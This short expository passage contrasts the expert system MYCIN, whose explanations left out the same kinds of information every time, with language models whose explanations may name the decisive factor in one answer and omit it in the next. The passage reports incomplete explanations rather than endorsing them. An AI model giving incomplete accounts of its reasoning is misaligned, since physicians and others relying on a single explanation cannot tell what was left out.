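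MYCIN's explanations always left out the same kinds of information, such as the grounds for a rule, so physicians could learn what was missing. A language model may mention the decisive factor in one answer and omit it from the next, even when the question is the same. Tests can estimate how often this happens, but a physician reading a single explanation can't tell from the text whether it omits the decisive factor.
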